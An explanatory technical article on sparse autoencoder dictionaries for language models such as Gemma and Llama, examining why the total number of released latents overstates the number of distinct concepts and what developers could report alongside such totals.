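A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries within a larger one. Training picks a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes and requires the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the input on their own for every $m$ in the set. The reconstruction part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

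In a nested dictionary, a concept in the smallest size is also in all the larger ones, under the same index. Gemma Scope's seven separate widths at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B contain 2,080,768 latents in total. One nested dictionary could offer the same seven sizes with 1,048,576.

Nesting also weakens the incentive for absorption. In the earlier example of "short", suppose the "starts with S" direction and the word's own direction each have length 1. Suppose also that the S latent comes first in the dictionary and the "short" latent second, and that training scores the first latent alone as well as both together.

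| On the word "short" | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error with both latents available | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with the first latent alone | 1 | 2 |

Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now raises the smaller dictionary's error by 1, so with Gemma Scope's penalty it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. However, if no nested dictionary includes the S latent without the "short" latent, the original incentive to absorb remains.

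Splitting depends on the chosen sizes in a similar way. In the example with three colours and three shapes, six separate latents reconstruct all nine inputs. A nested dictionary of six combined latents would miss three inputs completely, so including that size in training favours the separate latents if $\lambda$ is small enough. If the smallest size is nine, all the combinations fit and the dictionary can split the concepts as before.

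*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* found less absorption in Gemma 2 2B but slightly worse reconstruction. Worse reconstruction is expected because the dictionary uses two active latents on "short" where absorption would need one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation at a given L0. The paper's meta-SAE results suggest that nested training also reduces the number of combined latents, but they don't directly measure how often concepts split.

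### What Gemma Scope 2 changes

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. Most of its dictionaries still cover a single layer (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

| Type | Layers covered by one dictionary | Where available | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | 1 | Every layer, all sizes | 16K, 262K |
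| Additional SAEs | 1 | Four layers, all sizes | 16K to 262K; up to 1M for the residual stream |
| Transcoders | 1 | Every layer, all sizes | 16K, 262K; also 65K at four layers |
| Crosscoders | 4 | All sizes | 65K to 1M |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All | 270M and 1B only | 262K, 524K |

The SAEs available at every layer of the five pretrained models, which have 188 layers between them, contain about 157 million latents at one sparsity level. That is more than four times the total for the original Gemma Scope, so adding up the widths will count even more repetitions than before.

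The crosscoders cover layers about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. Each latent reads from one of these four layers and reconstructs that layer and any later ones in the set. Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder with this one-way restriction needed three to four times as many latents to match an unrestricted one. So the number of latents in a shared dictionary depends on its design as well as on the concepts in the model.

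To save computation, McDougall and colleagues at DeepMind started each multi-layer dictionary from latents in the single-layer ones. When they simply joined the two sets of weights, they often selected latents from different layers that represented much the same concept. They therefore worked forward from the earliest layer, and each time they selected a latent, they excluded the most similar latent at each later layer. They measured similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector, which indicates how strongly the first would activate the second. As described, the rule has no minimum similarity, so it could also exclude latents for different concepts.

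Google DeepMind also trained the single-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says can reduce absorption. It still released each width as a separate dictionary, so the same concept can appear at several widths. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Matryoshka training helps with splitting.

A further penalty targets latents that fire very often, and an aggressive version removed every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. That version could eliminate many of the opposite-direction pairs that Dorrell describes, which fire at least that often. The sparsity penalty now pushes L0 toward a chosen value instead of growing with every active latent. More similar sparsity across layers should make their latents easier to match, but combining two latents still leaves room for another, as in Llama Scope.

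For the instruction-tuned models, DeepMind continued training from the pretrained models' dictionaries. A latent therefore starts with the same index and similar weights in both versions, which makes the two copies easy to pair. For selected settings, the suite also includes dictionaries trained from different random seeds. Researchers can use these to estimate how many latents fail to match because of chance differences in training.

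### Where sharing goes wrong

A crosscoder can merge two concepts that usually occur together. For example, an early layer might represent the word "contract" while a later one represents legal language in general. If the two usually appear together in the training text, a single latent could cover both, with a different decoder direction at each layer. Its label would probably describe legal contracts, and someone counting latents would miss one of the concepts.

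Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder with a million latents on a middle layer of two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, from before and after fine-tuning. Only four to five thousand latents were specific to each version, which suggests that separate dictionaries for the two versions would mostly repeat each other. Almost all the shared latents had very similar decoder directions in both versions, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or even negative. The team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but didn't investigate further.

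Sharing a dictionary across layers also doesn't prevent splitting within it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each relevant latent in their cross-layer transcoder fired on only some of the prompts, and latents in larger transcoders seemed even more specific. The team had to group related latents by hand to make their circuit diagrams readable.

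## How many distinct concepts the labels stand for

Researchers can group related latents by hand for a circuit diagram of a dozen prompts, but grouping them across a whole suite requires an automatic rule. The number of groups depends heavily on that rule. The table separates four quantities that a single total can conflate, using the 26 residual-stream dictionaries of width 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B as an example.

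| Quantity | Value in the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Latents released | 425,984 | The developers' choice of layers and widths |
| Latents labelled | Many of the 81,920 in five dictionaries that Neuronpedia relabelled, and an unknown number elsewhere | The text sample, the explainer and the budget |
| Groups of matched latents | Between 16,384 and 425,984 if each latent has at most one link to the layer before | The matching rule |
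| Concepts the model represents | Unknown | The model, and the definition of a concept |

The number of concepts doesn't depend on the dictionaries. Groups of matched latents usually stand in for concepts, but a group can contain two concepts, and a concept can be spread over several groups or have no latent at all.

Even in the ideal case, a dictionary's width gives only an upper limit on the number of distinct concepts it holds. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that for every concept to have its own latent, a dictionary needs at least as many latents as there are concepts. A dictionary of width 16,384 can therefore give at most 16,384 concepts their own latents, however many the model represents.

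### How the matching rule sets the number of groups

Suppose that a share $p$ of each layer's latents continue a latent from the layer before, and that the rest are new. Layer 0 starts 16,384 groups, and each of the 25 later layers starts another $16{,}384\,(1-p)$. The total is

$$G = 16{,}384 \times \bigl(1 + 25\,(1-p)\bigr).$$

| Share continued, $p$ | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 |
| 0.9 | 57,344 |
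| 0.5 | 221,184 |
| 0.2 | 344,064 |
| 0 | 425,984 |

These figures are illustrations, since the real share varies from layer to layer. But published persistence results give some idea of the range. With Cho and colleagues' cosine cut-off of 0.3, the share of Gemma's latents that ended was 83 per cent after layer 0, 52 per cent after layer 1 and under 5 per cent after that. Linking every other latent to its nearest successor gives at most

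$$16{,}384 \times (1 + 0.83 + 0.52 + 23 \times 0.05) = 57{,}344$$

groups, which happens to match the row for $p = 0.9$. (These links run forward through the model instead of backward, but each accepted link removes one group either way.)

Under Balcells and colleagues' stricter correlation test, between half and four fifths of GPT-2's latents appeared or disappeared at each layer. If Gemma's latents did the same, they would form 221,184 to 344,064 groups. The highest estimate is six times the lower one, and much of that difference could come from the test.

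The way DeepMind trained Gemma Scope may also affect $p$. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the suite started from the same random seed. They think SAE Match's good results on neighbouring layers probably depend on this. If several decompositions of a layer are about equally good, dictionaries with the same starting weights may converge to similar ones. That would raise $p$ even if the model itself were no more repetitive.

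A further problem arises when a rule links only neighbouring layers. Suppose a direction rotates three times in the same plane, and each rotation leaves a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the previous version. Each rotation is about 26 degrees, so the first and last versions are 78 degrees apart and their cosine similarity is only

$$4(0.9)^3 - 3(0.9) = 0.216 .$$

Linking neighbours still puts all four latents in one group. This effect, called chaining, can join latents that would not match if compared directly.

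A stricter rule could require every pair in a group to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In this example, latents two layers apart have a similarity of 0.62, so no group can contain more than two latents. Pairing the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives two groups. Pairing the second with the third leaves the other two on their own and gives three groups. Because similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, the same four latents can make one, two or three groups, depending on the rule and which latents it pairs.

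Judging how serious the problem is requires comparing the first and last versions directly, because the similarities between neighbours are the same whether each rotation continues around one plane or moves the direction into a new dimension. In the second case, the first and last versions have a cosine similarity of $0.9^3 = 0.73$ and would still match. SAE Match's labels stayed recognisably similar for only about five layers, which suggests that groups spanning the whole model often join different concepts.

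### Labels that score well without a learned concept

Repetition across layers and widths and splitting within a dictionary both add labels without adding concepts. It is harder to judge how much of the similarity within one dictionary is true repetition. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) looked at sibling latents, which sit close together in a learned hierarchy, in dictionaries for the vision models CLIP and DINO. About 1,700 latents for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Two latents that fire equally often reach 0.5 when they share two thirds of their firings. The paper calls these latents potentially redundant, because an automatic test can't easily distinguish a duplicate from a closely related concept.

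A label can also be accurate when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix, including the word embeddings, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each dictionary and to judge from the labels whether highlighted words activated those latents.

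Label scores from trained and randomised networks overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was wider for small models. In a control where each word received a new random vector every time it occurred, scores were close to chance. The labels for the randomised networks therefore described real patterns in the activations. A random network still gives the word "download" similar vectors whenever it appears, so a dictionary can learn a latent for the word and an explainer can label that latent correctly.

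In randomised networks, latents at every depth tended to fire on one token or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A label for a single word is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a concept during training, even if the label has a high score. Such labels in Gemma Scope can still be correct, since a trained model also has to represent which word it is processing.

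In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained restricted dictionaries of 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The decoder directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In a sample of 200 latents from each dictionary, the average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary of the same type. Adding one of these restricted dictionaries to a public suite would raise its total by 73,728 latents, and the label scores would give almost no sign of a problem.

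The restriction still allowed learning, because a direction can move 37 degrees before its similarity falls to 0.8, and the encoder was free to change completely. With the encoder frozen at random values instead, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Many of the well-labelled latents in the restricted dictionaries may therefore have responded to real concepts even though their decoder directions were a poor guide to how the model represents them.

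Retraining a dictionary with another seed can reveal problems that label scores don't detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, some latents still had high label scores, but the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. In dictionaries for the trained model, a large group of latents recurred over a wide range of cosine similarity cut-offs.

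Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical test to look for spurious latents. The test asks whether a latent carries information about a particular task, here whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. For each latent, Enkhbayar generated a knockoff, an artificial set of activations designed to have the same correlations with the other latents but no information about sentiment beyond what the real latents provide. A regression then used real latents and knockoffs together to predict sentiment, and each latent received the score

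$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the real latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its knockoff. A latent with no relevant information should lose to its knockoff about as often as it wins. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences. Of these latents, 129 (25 per cent) passed at a cut-off that should keep false discoveries to 10 per cent on average. A latent for a real concept such as dates or place names should still fail a sentiment test, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations.

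The test may also reject duplicates that represent sentiment perfectly, because if two latents are exact copies, neither adds information once the other is in the regression. The knockoffs came from a Gaussian approximation, which may not suit activations that are mostly zero. The result is stronger evidence that a search for sentiment latents will produce many false positives than it is that three quarters of a dictionary's labels are meaningless.

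### Concepts that the count leaves out

A total can be too high even when the dictionary misses concepts. Korznikov and colleagues showed how much a dictionary can miss, using artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave each dictionary exactly 3,200 latents, one for each direction. When some directions were much more common than others, all four dictionary designs they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them, including the JumpReLU design that Gemma Scope uses, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions (fewer than 300), mostly the most common ones.

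TopK, the design used to train Llama Scope, recovered 43 per cent of the directions. When every direction was equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent, while the other three designs found almost none. The directions in this data were random and occurred independently, so real activations may be easier or harder to decompose. But the experiment shows that neither a correct total nor good reconstruction guarantees that a dictionary contains the correct directions.

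The dictionaries in both suites also leave part of the activations unexplained. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the 16,384-latent dictionary misses about 25 per cent of the variance. We can't tell from this percentage how many concepts are missing. A direction that appears on one token in 100,000 contributes a hundredth as much variance as an equally strong one that appears on one token in 1,000, so the missing quarter could contain thousands of rare concepts or a few common ones. Some of it may also be structure that isn't well described by a sum of directions.

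Paulo and Belrose's experiments with different seeds suggest that any one dictionary omits concepts that another would include. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a pair as shared only if both matchings produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two dictionaries of width 131K trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B overlapped by 30 per cent, so together they contain about 223,000 distinct latents.

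Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries of width 32,768 on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Together the nine contain roughly 103,000 such latents, more than three times the width of a single dictionary. These latents had lower label scores on average, but some were clearly interpretable. One, labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. Its closest assigned partner in another run responded to isolated characters in foreign-language text. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, so it shows that a run can miss a recognisable concept but not how often this happens.

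Seed disagreement also makes the grouping formula overcount. Suppose a model's layers changed nothing, but a developer trained each of 26 dictionaries from a different seed. The correct number of groups would be the number of concepts at a single layer. With the recurrence rate seen in GPT-2, $p$ would be about 0.75 and the formula would give 118,784 groups. At 30 per cent agreement, it would give 303,104.

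However, a latent can go unmatched because two dictionaries divide the same part of the activation space differently, rather than because one is missing a concept. In a plane, for example, one run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane with non-negative activations. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5, so with a cut-off of 0.7, none would match and all six would be counted as distinct latents.

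Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in no more than 5 per cent. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for the first run's. In artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, dictionaries nearly always recovered the ordinary ones, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time.

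The artificial example shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all of them. In GPT-2, the unstable latents effectively spanned about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts the same pattern by analogy with simpler linear autoencoders. The best solutions for those autoencoders all recover the same subspace, but training determines the directions within it.

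For counting, this means that pooling runs can count the same region repeatedly, while a single run may fail to identify the particular directions that the model uses there. The unstable latents do seem to matter less individually. Removing them from GPT-2's dictionary did far less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. (The numbers differ because unstable latents fire less often.)

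The team's own dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were more consistent. At width 16,384, 56 per cent of latents were stable and 1.3 per cent unstable, with the rest in between. At width 65,536, 48 per cent were stable and 2.4 per cent unstable. The 30 per cent for Llama isn't directly comparable, because it came from a wider dictionary for an MLP and a test that also required the encoder weights to match.

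Some concepts may have no single latent in any run. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that age, temperature, colour and the days of the week form curved shapes in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Llama Scope covers. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

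A dictionary can tile such a shape, as in the earlier circle example, or represent it with a small group of latents that fire together at every point. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two, with some latents covering narrow ranges and others overlapping, which they call dilution. For temperature, this could produce separate labels for freezing weather, fevers and oven settings, but none for temperature itself. The count would then include several latents for one concept.

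Bhalla and colleagues find such groups by looking for latents that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. Latents that jointly represent a shape tend to fire together, while those that divide it up tend not to. They report that similarity between directions alone may not be enough to find these groups, so a search for duplicates by decoder cosine could leave the latents for one concept in separate groups.

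Counting sets of active latents instead of individual ones is also difficult, because a noun's set can change when adjectives are added. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents fired on a noun in Gemma 3 270M, then added adjectives. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original latents stopped firing, and the share rose with each adjective. If the sets simply added together, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow".

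Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the team saw similar losses with Matryoshka dictionaries, which aim to reduce it. In middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents were still detectable at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. A set of latents can still carry useful meaning, since the team found that passages with similar sets often shared a topic. But the set for "shovel" changes with its context, so counting distinct sets would greatly overcount concepts.

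### Whether there is a number to find

Peng and colleagues make the best case that wider dictionaries reveal real distinctions. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atomic features, and that all combinations of $K$ features occur with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least $2K$ latents on some inputs. For example, a dictionary might save space with one entry for "tree beside a sidewalk". But it would need a second entry that cancels the sidewalk to describe a tree on its own, so it would have no advantage over a dictionary with separate entries for trees and sidewalks.

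The earlier colour-shape example seems to contradict this only because every colour and shape in it had the same strength, which let nine combined latents reconstruct everything with only one active at a time. If "red" could be strong while "square" was weak, a single "red squares" latent couldn't reproduce both exactly. The more independently real concepts vary in strength, the less combining them helps in training, so how much they vary this way is an important question for the theory.

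Their experiments on embedding models support part of the theory. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of width 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. One latent in the narrow dictionary responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers toy and film franchise. The widest dictionary had a separate latent for each, so sharing a latent in the narrow dictionary doesn't make them one concept.

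Some splitting also disappeared when the team reduced the sparsity. The latent for words beginning with "a" covered those words less completely as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the widest ones. This dip vanished when the narrower dictionaries could use as many active latents as the widest. Developers might avoid some splitting by allowing more latents to fire.

This doesn't justify treating width as a count of concepts. The matched 70 per cent is about 2,900 latents, or 2 per cent of the widest dictionary, so it is weak evidence about the other 128,000. The number of concepts that the theorem guarantees also grows more slowly than width. If a concept's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary must be four times as wide to double that number, although the team's simulations recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

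Paulo and Belrose doubt that there is a universal list of concepts. They describe a dictionary as one useful way of dividing activation space into categories, which can be divided again. For example, the days of the week could be treated as one concept (the day), seven concepts or a continuous range, and it is hard to call any of these answers wrong because Wednesday changes smoothly into Thursday. This view fits the findings that dictionaries trained with different random seeds disagree and that no single width gives canonical units.

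Even without an exact number, some estimates are better than others. Almost any definition would count two latents at neighbouring layers as one concept if they have nearly the same direction, fire on the same tokens and have the same effect on the output. Stable latents in GPT-2 were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match at the next layer, so the concepts that dictionaries find most reliably may also be the ones that a suite repeats most often.

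The number of distinct concepts is easier to define for a specific task. Two latents can then count as the same concept if replacing one with the other doesn't change how the model performs the task. In the colour-shape example, a model that only has to name the colour needs three concepts, with all the "red" combinations in one group. If it must also name the shape, it needs six. An experiment can determine the number for a particular task, but not for every possible purpose.

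In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts of five models, including Gemma 2 2B, that matter on each example of a task, then checked how many of those parts also mattered on at least half of the other examples. The median overlap was 89 per cent when the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, but 4 per cent when they were individual MLP neurons. Two methods of choosing the important components also gave quite different sets, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. A task-based count of latents would probably depend on similar choices, so it needs a stated method as well as a stated task.

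### What to report with a total

A developer who publishes the size of a suite could make the number much more informative by adding the following:

- **Coverage:** the models, layers, sites and widths in the total, with each sparsity version counted separately or left out.
- **Labels:** how many latents fire on a named text sample, how many have labels and which explainer wrote them.
- **Matching:** the measure and cut-off, whether several latents can share a partner, and whether a group requires every pair to match or only neighbours. Group counts at several cut-offs would show how much the rule matters.
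- **Effects:** how many matched pairs change the model's output in the same way. Li suggests giving this number beside the number of pairs with a high decoder cosine.
- **Seeds:** how many latents reappear in a new training run, or a consistency score such as PW-MCC, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes as a complementary measure of reliability.
- **Controls:** label scores from the same process on a randomised model or a dictionary with frozen parts.
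- **Omissions:** the share of variance that the dictionaries fail to explain, and how much the model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace its activations.

An estimate of the number of distinct concepts in the 26 Gemma dictionaries could report 425,984 latents in at most 57,344 groups, with latents in neighbouring layers linked if their decoder cosine is 0.3 or more. It should also state that all the dictionaries started from one seed and that the layer 12 dictionary leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained. To complete the estimate, someone would still have to count the groups at stricter cut-offs, retrain the dictionaries from other seeds and test whether matched latents at different layers have the same effects.
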